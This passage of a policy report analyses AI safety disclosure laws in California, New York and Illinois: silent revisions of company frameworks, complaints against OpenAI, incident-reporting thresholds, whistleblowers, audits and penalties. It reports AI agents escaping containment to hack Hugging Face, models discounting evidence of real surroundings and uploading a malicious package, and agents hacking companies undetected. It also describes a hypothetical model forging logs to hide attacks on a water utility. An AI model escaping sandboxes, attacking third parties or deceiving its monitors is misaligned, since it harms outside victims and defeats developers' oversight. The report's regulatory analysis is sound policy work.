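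### What changes when companies revise their frameworks

Zhu systematically tried to measure this problem using all 43 public versions of twelve developers' frameworks. Most of these were the companies' own safety policies, not documents written for SB 53. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. A change counted as material if it altered who had to act, what the commitment covered, what triggered it, how strongly it bound the company, what the company would disclose, or what followed from a result.

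Zhu then compared each material change with the company's own account of the revision, such as a list of changes or a blog post. A change was announced if a reader of that account would know that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It was partly announced if the account mentioned the commitment, or the group it belonged to, but not the direction or substance of the change. Otherwise it was silent. The main measure is the silent revision rate:

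strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0 in February 2026. Of the 86 material changes, it did not announce 27 (31 percent) and only partly announced another 31, so 67 percent were not fully announced. Anthropic explained at length why it was giving up its promise to pause on its own, but never mentioned dropping a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

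Across the eight revisions that came with an account, the strict rate was 64 percent and the lenient rate 30 percent. xAI's four revisions had no account. Across all twelve pairs, 75 percent of the changes to existing commitments weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document. In its 2023 framework, for instance, OpenAI promised to keep enabling outside research and government access. The 2025 version has only an optional clause on third-party evaluation, and its twelve-item list of changes doesn't include this difference.

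The finding that most companies loosened their commitments is fairly secure, since it holds if any one company is left out of the data. The finding that they hide the loosening is weaker. On the strict measure, 70 percent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings, but on the lenient measure the figures are 33 and 30 percent. Companies apparently mention both kinds of change about equally often, but are vaguer about the ones that weaken a promise.

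The method has limits too. Models from Anthropic's Claude family did the first coding and the rechecks, and no person coded the documents independently of Zhu, who designed the rules. The models often disagreed about whether a change was announced or only partly announced. Counting each section of a framework once, instead of each commitment, also lowers the strict rate to 49 percent.

The strict rate was 60 percent for revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67 percent for those after. With only three revisions in the first group and five in the second, these rates don't show that the law failed, and SB 53 may not apply to most of these documents. But Zhu identifies a gap in the statute, which is that a company can justify changing its framework without listing what it changed. Zhu proposes that developers list every material change and its direction. A marked-up copy showing each deletion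 and insertion would provide most of this information. Anthropic has published one for five of its seven policy revisions, though not for version 3.0.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Chief executive Sam Altman said it was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk under the Preparedness Framework. Within days the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, accused the company of violating SB 53. OpenAI disputed the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

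OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards when a model poses a high cybersecurity risk, to stop it from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said that OpenAI appeared to have released GPT-5.3-Codex without them. OpenAI replied that it hadn't needed them, because they apply only when high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said the model lacked that ability. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", but said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report it published with the model.

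If the model had long-range autonomy, OpenAI broke its framework on either reading. OpenAI denied that it did, based on indirect tests and the judgment of internal experts, and acknowledged that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. If the model did not have long-range autonomy, whether OpenAI broke its framework depends on which reading is right. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, wrote after reading the documents that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

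The timing is the weakest part of OpenAI's defence. SB 53 would have let the company rewrite the sentence before the release and give its reasons. Instead, OpenAI explained the sentence in a document released with the model. If the explanation narrowed the duty, it was arguably a material modification of the framework, and OpenAI should have published it as one, which it had no need to do if the explanation only restated what the framework had always meant. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the episode "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. A company can choose its own plan and change it, as long as it doesn't violate the plan or lie about it.

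A court would first have to decide whose reading of the framework to accept. In contract law, judges often read an ambiguous term against the party that wrote it, which would favour the Midas Project. SB 53 contains no such rule for frameworks, and a company facing a penalty could argue that the court should accept any reasonable reading under which it complied. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) write in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that what constitutes a violation of a developer's own framework "remains legally unclear". Until a court settles the matter, vague drafting protects the company. If OpenAI's framework had listed the safeguards required for every model with high cybersecurity risk, anyone could have compared the list with the safety report.

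The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The state has not announced any finding or penalty over the complaint.

### The second complaint

The same dispute would be harder to start under the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published three months later. It has no rule linking a level of cybersecurity risk to safeguards against a deceptive model. OpenAI promises to tailor its measures to a model's capability "as appropriate".

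The new framework soon led to a different complaint. In September 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reported the Midas Project's allegation that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. OpenAI had set up risk tiers in May, but did not publish any for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. It instead assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework. According to the Midas Project, that framework has no assessment for loss of control, one of the four categories in the new one. OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied, and described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

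This complaint depends less on ambiguous wording than the first. Although OpenAI never expressly promised to publish a tier for each model, it wrote that it "currently" estimates the severity and probability of loss-of-control risks under the new framework. The statute requires a large developer to summarise such assessments and their results when it releases a model. If OpenAI made the assessment, it should have published a summary by the release date. If it made no assessment, it seems to have broken its framework.

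OpenAI's best reply would be that it published the required information under a different heading, since SB 53 requires summaries but not particular headings. The alignment section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers tests of whether the model misbehaves when it has the chance and whether it reasons about how to satisfy its graders. That reply might succeed for the tests, but it would be less convincing for the results, because a reader of the card can't tell which of OpenAI's three tiers the company thinks the model has reached.

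In late September, Attorney General Rob Bonta served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI. According to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the subpoena is part of a formal investigation into a different matter, the Hugging Face incident, though the department is also monitoring the industry's compliance with California law.

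## How states can check what developers say

The Midas Project could challenge OpenAI because it could compare the company's framework with its safety reports. This method can reveal contradictions in what a developer publishes, but not false statements that are consistent with each other. To detect those, a state needs information that the developer didn't choose to publish, which can come from incident reports, employees, an investigation by the attorney general or, in Illinois only, independent auditors.

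### What counts as a critical safety incident

The three statutes list the same four kinds of event. A frontier developer must file a report with the state if:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
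- a frontier model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit it doesn't count.

Developers must report stolen weights or loss of control if even one person is injured. The threshold for reporting harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises is probably much higher. A catastrophic risk is defined as a risk of more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion of damage, so the most natural reading is that it materialises when harm on that scale occurs. Someone could argue that ten deaths from a nerve agent made with a model's help mean a catastrophic risk has partly materialised. A cautious developer would report those deaths, but the wording doesn't clearly require it.

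Deception is therefore the only event on the list that a developer must report before any harm occurs. If foreign spies copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to report the theft alone. It also would not have to report a customer who used a model to work through most of the steps of making a nerve agent, if it caught him before he hurt anyone. *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Governor Newsom of California signed on 18 September, cites several apparent attempts by individuals to use AI products to create bioweapons. Unless those attempts injured people on a large scale, SB 53 probably did not require any developer to tell the state about them.

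The wording on deception is also hard to apply. A model that forges a log entry has plainly deceived its developer, but one that exploits a software flaw to escape its sandbox, the isolated environment it is supposed to run in, has defeated a control and may not have deceived anyone. The exception for evaluations is sensible, because without it developers would have to report their own successful safety tests, but it covers only tests designed to elicit such deception. It would probably not apply if a model unexpectedly began to hide its activity from the company during a test of hacking skill.

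SB 53's chapter on whistleblowers contains a second, broader definition that covers all foundation models and includes stolen weights that lead only to property damage. This definition only helps determine which employees the chapter protects and doesn't widen the duty to report.

### When the deadlines start

California gives a developer 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident to report it to Cal OES. The statute, as AGORA reproduces it, doesn't define discovery. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives a developer 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred, or from learning enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. Illinois also allows 72 hours but uses only the reasonable-belief test. In all three states, a developer that discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury must tell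 the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

New York nearly adopted California's terms. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), Governor Hochul first proposed a 15-day deadline and would have required companies to report only incidents that had definitely taken place. Legislators won a shorter deadline and a looser standard for when companies must report. The looser standard may matter more, because investigating a model's behaviour can take months, and a company that must report only confirmed incidents can delay its report by continuing to investigate.

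Suppose a developer uses a new frontier model internally to manage its computers. On Monday 1 March 2027, an engineer notices gaps in the logs. At noon on Wednesday, the safety team finds that the model forged entries to hide its attempts to break into a water utility. At 8 p.m. on Friday, the team learns that the model has reached the controls that set the dose of chemicals in the drinking water. The company finishes its investigation on Wednesday 10 March and formally concludes that a critical safety incident occurred.

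| Report | What starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| New York and Illinois | The forged entries, at noon on 3 March | Noon on 6 March |
| Police or public safety agency, all three states | The danger to the water supply, at 8 p.m. on 5 March | 8 p.m. on 6 March |
| California, if the forged entries count as discovery | The forged entries, on 3 March | 18 March |
| California, if only the formal conclusion counts | The conclusion, on 10 March | 25 March |

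The gaps in the logs on Monday probably don't trigger any reporting deadline, since a software fault could explain them. New York's text is also ambiguous because it joins its two triggers with "or". A developer might claim it could wait for its formal conclusion and report by 13 March. That reading would make the reasonable-belief trigger pointless, so a court would probably enforce the earlier date.

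The report can be very short. It must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. Each state's form also includes a question about whether the incident involved internal use. None of the statutes requires the developer to hand over logs, explain the cause or report again when it learns more, though it may amend its report. New York's office can consider asking for more, including information gathered after an incident.

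Incident reports also depend on the developer noticing the event and classifying it correctly. If a model deceives its monitors, the developer will not know to file a report. Newsom's order says that AI agents had worked, in some instances "undetected for months", to hack other companies. The states also let members of the public report incidents, which may help if the victim notices before the developer does, but the agencies are required to review only the developers' reports.

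### Whether the 2026 break-ins were reportable

In 2026, models from several developers broke into other organisations' computers. The best-known cases involved OpenAI and Anthropic. SB 53 was the only one of the three laws in force at the time.

A swarm of OpenAI agents escaped the environment meant to contain them and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

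Anthropic disclosed four cybersecurity incidents between July and September. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the company explained that testers had told its Claude models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt to conceal what they had done.

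Three of the four kinds of incident can be ruled out for both companies. Stolen weights and loss of control count only if they cause death or injury, and no death or injury from these break-ins has come to light. Both are therefore excluded even if OpenAI did lose control of its agents, as the word "escaped" suggests. The catastrophe item probably requires $1 billion in damage, and no one has reported damage close to that.

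The remaining category is deception. If Anthropic's account is right, its cases fall outside this category because the models attacked third parties rather than Anthropic's controls and didn't hide what they were doing. The cases would not have been exempt as tests, since Anthropic had designed the tests to measure hacking, not deception of the developer. But the exemption would matter only if the other conditions were met, and at least one was not.

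OpenAI's case is closer. Agents that escape containment have subverted a control, and a real attack on an outside platform is some evidence of increased catastrophic risk. The incident looks reportable if the agents disguised their activity from OpenAI's monitors, but it probably isn't if they only found a hole in the sandbox. The state's view that the threshold wasn't met suggests that they only found a hole, or that officials did not think the risk great enough. However, Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026) reports that the office of Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, considers it unclear whether any of the year's incidents had to be reported.

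Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so the public cannot find out whether either company filed one anyway unless the company or the state chooses to disclose it. A post on a company's website doesn't count as a report to Cal OES.

Whichever reading of the deception item is right, this is a poor result for a law meant to alert the government to loss of control. Companies publicly disclosed dozens of such incidents in 2026, but SB 53 did not clearly require anyone to report any of them. The shorter deadlines in New York and Illinois would not have helped, because those states copied California's definition.

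California officials have reached a similar conclusion. Newsom's order asked for advice on extending the definition to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including the recent ones. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in August that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards". *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced the state's recommendations, which include wider incident reporting. In December, Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill that would require developers to disclose loss-of-control incidents and would lower the casualty threshold for catastrophic risk from 50 to one. The disclosure requirement would cover the Hugging Face attack, but the lower threshold alone would not clearly do so, because no one is known to have been hurt.

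### What employees may reveal

An employee can tell the state about an incident that managers decided not to report or a safety test that they misdescribed. This is the most direct check on deliberate lies in these laws, but it works only if someone inside the company knows the truth and dares to report it.

SB 53 gives special protection to "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them, or use a contract to silence them, if they have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities create a catastrophic risk that specifically and substantially endangers the public, or that the company has broken SB 53's disclosure and reporting rules. The belief doesn't have to be correct. A safety researcher who reasonably believed that the Hugging Face attack was reportable,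 and told the attorney general that OpenAI had failed to report it, would be protected even if the state was correct that no report was due.

The protection covers warnings about danger as well as violations of law. In the earlier example of a company that openly releases a model with weak biological safeguards, an employee could therefore warn the attorney general even though the company had complied with its framework. The special protection applies only to reports made to the attorney general, federal authorities, managers and certain colleagues with the authority to investigate, so it doesn't cover talking to a journalist. It also doesn't cover reports to Cal OES, the office that receives the company's own incident reports, though California's general whistleblower law may protect an employee who goes there.

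Most of a developer's staff are not covered employees. An engineer who runs the data centre might be the first to notice a model copying itself, but would have to rely on the general law, which SB 53 leaves intact. A contractor hired to attack the company's safeguards is probably worse off, because the chapter refers only to employees. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. "Illusion" is too strong a word for the protections of those who remain covered, because SB 53 gives them unusually strong remedies in court. If an employee shows that whistleblowing probably contributed to a dismissal, for example, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway. The court can also order temporary protection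 during the case and make the company pay the employee's legal fees if it loses.

Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for complaints, send monthly updates to the employee who made the complaint, and share complaints every quarter with officers and directors, except those accused in them. This may get a warning past a manager who wants to bury it, but the state doesn't receive any information through this process.

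Illinois copied most of these rules and added its emergency management agency to the list of bodies that employees may approach, but it left out California's remedies. The Illinois act forbids retaliation but creates no private right to sue over it and doesn't include it among the violations that carry a penalty. An employee dismissed in retaliation would have to sue under the state's general Whistleblower Act. Illinois may also have made a drafting mistake. The act exempts employees' reports "made under Section 30" from freedom of information requests, but the whistleblowing rules are in Section 20, and Section 30 covers the act's relation to other laws. Until the legislature corrects this, employees who want to stay anonymous could reasonably worry that their reports might be released.

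New York's new article has no whistleblower section at all. Employees there depend on the state's general employment law.

### What the Illinois auditor checks

Illinois will require each large frontier developer to hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* misleadingly calls these audits "safety audits of frontier AI models".

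The auditor checks only whether the company has complied with Section 10 of the act, which contains the disclosure duties and the duty to follow the framework. The Illinois duty to have a framework also starts on 1 January 2028, so the first auditors will have only a short record to examine, although developers will have been following frameworks under California law since 2026. The framework must cover how a company identifies and responds to incidents, so the auditor will look at this. But incident reporting is in a different section, so the auditor doesn't have to check that the company reported each incident to the state.

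An audit could settle some factual disputes that outsiders cannot. In the earlier example of a developer whose framework promises filters that block 99 percent of dangerous requests, an auditor could check the test records and find that the real figure was 95 percent. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor could have examined the internal evidence for OpenAI's claim that the model lacked long-range autonomy. An audit would have helped less with the disagreement over what the framework's ambiguous sentence meant, because an auditor has no authority to decide that.

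The developer must give the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it published with redactions. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking. Some limits are reasonable, since leaked biological test results could be dangerous. But a ban on note-taking could make it hard for the auditor to support a finding that the developer disputes.

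The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assess internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible for safety have real power. The lead auditor must sign the report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

The state also gets a redacted copy, since the act provides access "with redactions" even when the agency or the attorney general asks for it. Officials who may have to bring a case therefore see less than the auditor the company hired. Another clause exempts any unredacted audit report in the state's possession from public records requests, which suggests that the drafters expected officials to obtain one sometimes, presumably through an investigation. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as it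 deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

### How New York's audit duty disappeared

Latham & Watkins notes that California and New York have no equivalent to Illinois's audit requirement, though both considered one. California legislators cut theirs from SB 53 before it passed. eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* described the bill New York's legislature approved in June 2025 as requiring third-party audits of compliance.

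Hochul signed the act on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it. The March 2026 amendments replaced the entire original article with one that does not require audits, although legislators recovered the 72-hour deadline in the negotiations. Like California's law, the new article requires developers to describe in their frameworks how they use third parties to assess risk, but a company can comply without hiring an auditor.

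### Who can audit a frontier developer, and who pays

The practical objection to compulsory audits is that few people can do them. An auditor must understand tests for biological misuse, hacking and loss of control well enough to notice when a company has run them badly. Many people with this knowledge work for the developers or used to. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53 by Ziosi (2026) and a dozen co-authors, happens to illustrate how small the field is. By the time it came out in November 2026, one of its authors had moved to Cal OES and another to Anthropic, and one of its advisers had joined OpenAI.

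Illinois requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but frontier safety has nothing comparable to the standards accountants have had for decades. Two competent auditors could therefore examine the same company and disagree about what counts as substantial compliance.

An auditor under the Illinois act doesn't need a theory of safe AI to find out whether a company ran the tests it promised, whether the results were above its own threshold, and who approved the release. Auditors check similar procedures in other industries, and the act lets an audit firm contract with specialists for the technical parts. The shortage of AI safety expertise is therefore a much smaller obstacle where a framework makes precise promises than where it leaves everything to the company's judgment, because the auditor then needs that expertise to decide whether the judgment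 was reasonable.

The pool of auditors may also grow by 2028. In September 2026, Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems for risk, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. His order gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for the independent organisations and until 1 December 2027 to complete its initial work under AB 1405. Both deadlines leave little time before the Illinois duty starts. Ziosi and the other Carnegie writers also say that California needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". They don't treat the shortage as a reason to do without verification, and a market for auditors seems unlikely to develop if nobody has to hire one.

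The second objection is that the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and can choose a different firm next year. Illinois forbids the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and forbids payments that depend on the audit's result. The report must also disclose any conflicts of interest among the people who did the work, such as an employee who owns shares in the developer. These rules stop the crudest forms of influence, but an auditor could still be lenient in the hope of being hired again. The act doesn't require developers to change auditors after a number of years, and it sets no penalty for an auditor who does a bad job.

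Companies also pay the accountants who audit their books, and most investors find those audits worth having. But Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts under the same arrangement, and a federal regulator now inspects financial auditors. Illinois has no such inspector for AI auditors. Having the state assign the evaluators, as some have proposed in California, would more directly remove the incentive to please the developer. Still, an auditor paid by the developer is a better check than none if it has access to the records, particularly when the developer has plainly failed to follow its framework, because that is hard to excuse in a signed report.

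### What the attorney general can do

Only the state attorney general can sue for civil penalties when a developer breaks the disclosure rules. A victim of an AI-enabled attack can't sue a developer under these laws for hiding the risk, although other laws may allow a claim. The attorney general's main advantage is the power to demand evidence, as California's Rob Bonta did when he subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident. He could open that investigation even though the state had said SB 53 did not require the company to report the attack.

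An attorney general needs a reason to suspect something before investigating, and has to get it from the other checks or the press. How well this information reaches the attorney general varies by state. Illinois developers must send incident reports to both the attorney general and the agency. California developers send them only to Cal OES, which may forward them to the attorney general, though the attorney general receives whistleblowers' reports directly. New York's office must consider forwarding the incident reports it receives.

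| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office that receives incident reports | Cal OES | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Special whistleblower rules | Yes, with court remedies | None | Yes, without California's remedies |
| Independent audit | None | None | Annual, from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty, first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
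| Maximum penalty, each later violation | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| Who pays for administration | No fee on developers | Large developers | Large developers |

Summaries of the laws often get the penalties wrong, usually by repeating an earlier draft. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, for example, gives a maximum of $10 million for repeated violations of SB 53. The enacted law caps penalties at $1 million per violation, with no higher rate for repeat offenders. eWeek's $30 million figure for New York likewise comes from the 2025 bill.

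These are small sums for the companies concerned. A company counts as large only if its revenue exceeds $500 million, so $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of any large company's revenue. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, put its annualised revenue at more than $20 billion at the end of 2025. At that rate, OpenAI takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes.

Even the combined penalties for several violations would be small. In a September 2026 complaint, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had breached SB 53 at least three times. If a court found three violations and imposed the maximum penalty for each, OpenAI would owe $3 million. Under the New York or Illinois scale it would owe $7 million, counting one first violation and two later ones. However, the statutes don't specify how to count violations. Failing to publish a summary for six months could count as one violation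 or as a new one every day. New York and Illinois do set a daily penalty of $1,000 for a large developer that fails to register, which comes to $365,000 a year.

For most developers, the fine alone is a weak reason to tell the truth. A public finding that a company lied about catastrophic risk could cost it far more in lost customers and in lawsuits under other laws, but that threat is real only if the state can discover the lie.

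### The offices that read the reports

None of the three statutes specifies how many people should do this work or what they should know about AI. California and Illinois gave it to agencies that mainly prepare for fires, floods and other disasters. These agencies are a sensible choice for handling reports of imminent danger, because they know whom to call, but they are less obviously suited to judging whether a developer's quarterly summary of the risks from its internal models is plausible. Cal OES seems to have begun acquiring some expertise, since it hired someone who helped write the Carnegie report.

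New York assigned oversight to a financial regulator, whose new office will write rules, enforce the law and set fees, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. In both New York and Illinois, each large developer pays a share of the running costs, so these offices can hire staff without competing for money in the state budget. California's SB 53 contains no such fee.

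Registration will also show which companies the laws apply to. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026) counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers in late January 2026, and only OpenAI as a large one, although Anthropic had already published a framework under SB 53. New York and Illinois must publish lists of the large developers that register. California keeps no such list, which makes it harder for the state to notice when a company hasn't filed a required report.

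Cal OES must produce annual reports on the incidents it has reviewed, starting on 1 January 2027. The annual reports from New York and Illinois will also cover incidents. All three states must combine and anonymise the information, but with so few developers filing reports, a description detailed enough to be useful may also identify the company.

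## Whether disclosure is enough

Even a complete and truthful disclosure makes nobody safer until someone responds to it. The California Legislature found in *California SB 53* (2025) that incident reporting lets the government "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" if dangerous capabilities emerge. The wider case for disclosure is that regulators, customers, investors, courts or rivals learn something new from what a developer publishes, then act in ways that cost it money or damage its reputation. The developer would take more care, either under that pressure or to avoid it.

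Disclosure may also help even if nobody reads it, because a company that has to write down how it would respond to the theft of a model may notice that it has no plan.

### Who would respond, and why they might not

State officials are the most obvious audience, but SB 53 gives them few ways to respond. In the earlier example of a developer that openly plans to release a model with weak biological safeguards, Cal OES could read the plan, but under the act it could only alert others, not stop the release.

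Customers have weak reasons to act on disclosures about catastrophic risk. A diner who reads a restaurant's hygiene grade is protecting herself, but a hospital that buys a chatbot mostly wants to know whether its answers are accurate. If the same model helps a stranger make a pathogen, the hospital is harmed about as much whether or not it was a customer.

Investors have money at stake, but limited liability caps their losses. If a company worth $50 billion causes a disaster that costs $500 billion, its shareholders lose at most $50 billion, so they have a financial reason to care about only a tenth of the damage.

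Courts can make a developer pay for more of the harm, and a published framework could help a plaintiff show what precautions the company itself thought sensible. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that the suit alleges the company did not adequately secure and monitor its models during testing. But a lawsuit usually comes after the harm, which is a serious drawback for harms as severe as a pandemic.

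Developers that read a rival's disclosures might copy a better safeguard, or learn that the rival does less and relax their own. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher whom White quotes, thinks companies largely skip basic safety practices because they "are not willing to risk falling behind". If he is right, the developers' main problem is competitive pressure rather than ignorance. Each might be willing to slow down if the others did, but publishing its plans doesn't bind the others to do so.

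### Learning about disasters that have not happened

Disclosure works best when people can compare what a company said with what happened afterwards, but catastrophes are too rare for that. Suppose five developers each have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and better safeguards would cut this to half a percent. The chance of no catastrophe over ten years would be about 61 percent (0.99^50) without the better safeguards and about 78 percent (0.995^50) with them. The public could therefore learn very little about the developers' safeguards from a decade without a catastrophe.

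Outsiders have to rely on test results and near misses, which few of them have the expertise to judge. SB 53 also does not require developers to report most near misses, which regulators could learn from before people die.

### The Toxics Release Inventory

The best-known American experiment with disclosure is the Toxics Release Inventory. Congress created it in 1986 in response to a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, that killed thousands of people in December 1984. Factories with at least ten employees that handle more than a set quantity of a listed chemical must tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) each year how many pounds of it they release into the air, water and land. The EPA publishes the figures for each factory and chemical. The inventory sets no limit on releases, so a factory may pollute as much as other laws allow if it reports the amount.

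The agency published the first figures in 1989. By the end of the 1990s, reported releases of the original chemicals had fallen by nearly half. Two studies also found evidence for steps close to those that supporters of disclosure describe, with investors as the audience. James Hamilton's *Pollution as News* (1995) found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the first figures came out. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen, in *Information as Regulation* (1997), found that the companies whose share prices fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries.

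It is much less clear how much of the overall fall came from disclosure. Nobody collected comparable figures before the inventory began, so there is no earlier trend to measure it against. Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, and factories were phasing out chemicals that damage the ozone layer at about the same time. Linda Bui's 2005 study of oil refineries suggested that their toxic releases may have fallen as a by-product of ordinary regulation of other pollutants.

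Some of the reported fall may not have happened. A factory that drops just below the reporting threshold disappears from the data, even if it still pollutes. Lori Bennear's *What Do We Really Know?* (2008) estimated that this could account for up to 40 percent of the reported decline in Massachusetts. The law also lets factories estimate their releases without measuring them. When Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared the reports with readings from the EPA's air monitors in 2006, large reported drops did not always match the drops in the air. The inventory probably reduced pollution, but the headline figure overstates the reduction that can be credited to it.

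Some features of the Toxics Release Inventory carry over to AI. The state laws also make companies report on themselves and publish the results under their own names. Managers who expect bad publicity may act before it arrives. In 1988, before the inventory's first figures came out, Monsanto promised to cut its toxic air emissions by 90 percent.

The inventory's main strength is that its figures are easy to compare. A pound of benzene is the same in Ohio and Texas, so a journalist can rank factories without knowing any chemistry. Factories also release chemicals every year, so their neighbours can see whether the amount is falling. AI companies' disclosures don't allow such comparisons, since nobody can rank OpenAI's "holistic judgment" against xAI's "risk acceptance criteria".

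The good evidence for disclosure comes from routine pollution. To prevent another sudden disaster like Bhopal, Congress went beyond the inventory and regulated what companies do. In 1990 it directed the EPA to make plants with dangerous quantities of chemicals adopt accident prevention programmes. In 1999 it restricted public access to those plants' worst-case scenarios, for fear that terrorists would use them.

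### Empty filings and weaker promises

The Reason Foundation supports SB 53 but warns that the quarterly summaries of internal risks could become "bureaucratic sludge" unless Cal OES analyses them and shares what it learns. The foundation overstates how rigid the duty is, since a developer can set another reasonable schedule instead of a quarterly one. Even a dull filing can be useful later, because it records what the company believed before something went wrong. But someone has to read the filings closely enough to notice changes from one to the next.

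Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* argues more broadly that SB 53 provides only "disclosure of intentions" when catastrophic risk calls for verified compliance. It rates the law against ten principles and finds that it at best partly meets each one. It marks the law down even on transparency, because nothing in the law checks whether readers understand the disclosures. The ratings are a poor guide to how well the law addresses catastrophic risk, since it also loses marks for omitting intellectual property in training data. The criticism about verification is stronger, and Illinois's audits will only partly address it.

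A company can also comply by promising almost nothing. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, notes that a developer could in effect write that "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks". No major developer has written anything so blunt, presumably because it would be embarrassing, which is some evidence that publicity has an effect. But vague language is much less embarrassing and leaves a developer almost as free to do what it likes.

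Making promises enforceable may encourage developers to write vaguer ones. Suppose a developer thinks it has a 90 percent chance of meeting a standard it would like to announce. If the promise is voluntary, missing the standard would hurt its reputation somewhat. Under SB 53, a miss could also bring a penalty of up to $1 million, so the expected penalty is at most $100,000. The developer's lawyers will worry more about it becoming the first company that a court finds in violation, and about how other plaintiffs would use the finding.

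The developers' behaviour so far is consistent with this worry but does not prove it. Microsoft cut its reviews to the legal minimum, xAI dropped its numerical limit on dishonesty, and Anthropic keeps its more ambitious policy separate from the one it wrote to comply with the law. Zhu's study found many weakened commitments but could not show that SB 53 caused them, and competition could explain much of the change.

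The usual reply, which is sometimes true, is that a modest promise a company must keep is worth more than an ambitious one it can abandon. A larger fine wouldn't settle the matter, because any penalty big enough to make companies keep their promises is also big enough to make them promise less. A minimum standard would settle it by requiring every framework to contain reasonable safeguards, so that a developer could not escape the duty by writing a weaker framework. ARI points out that the original version of the RAISE Act required reasonable safety protocols.

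### Evidence that comes too late or cannot be trusted

Waiting for evidence is riskiest if capabilities leap suddenly, and an analysis of SB 53 for the California Legislature raises that possibility. Lawmakers worry most about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over AI research and each generation speeds up work on the next. If a developer's models improved that quickly, its quarterly summary to Cal OES might describe a model it had already replaced several times.

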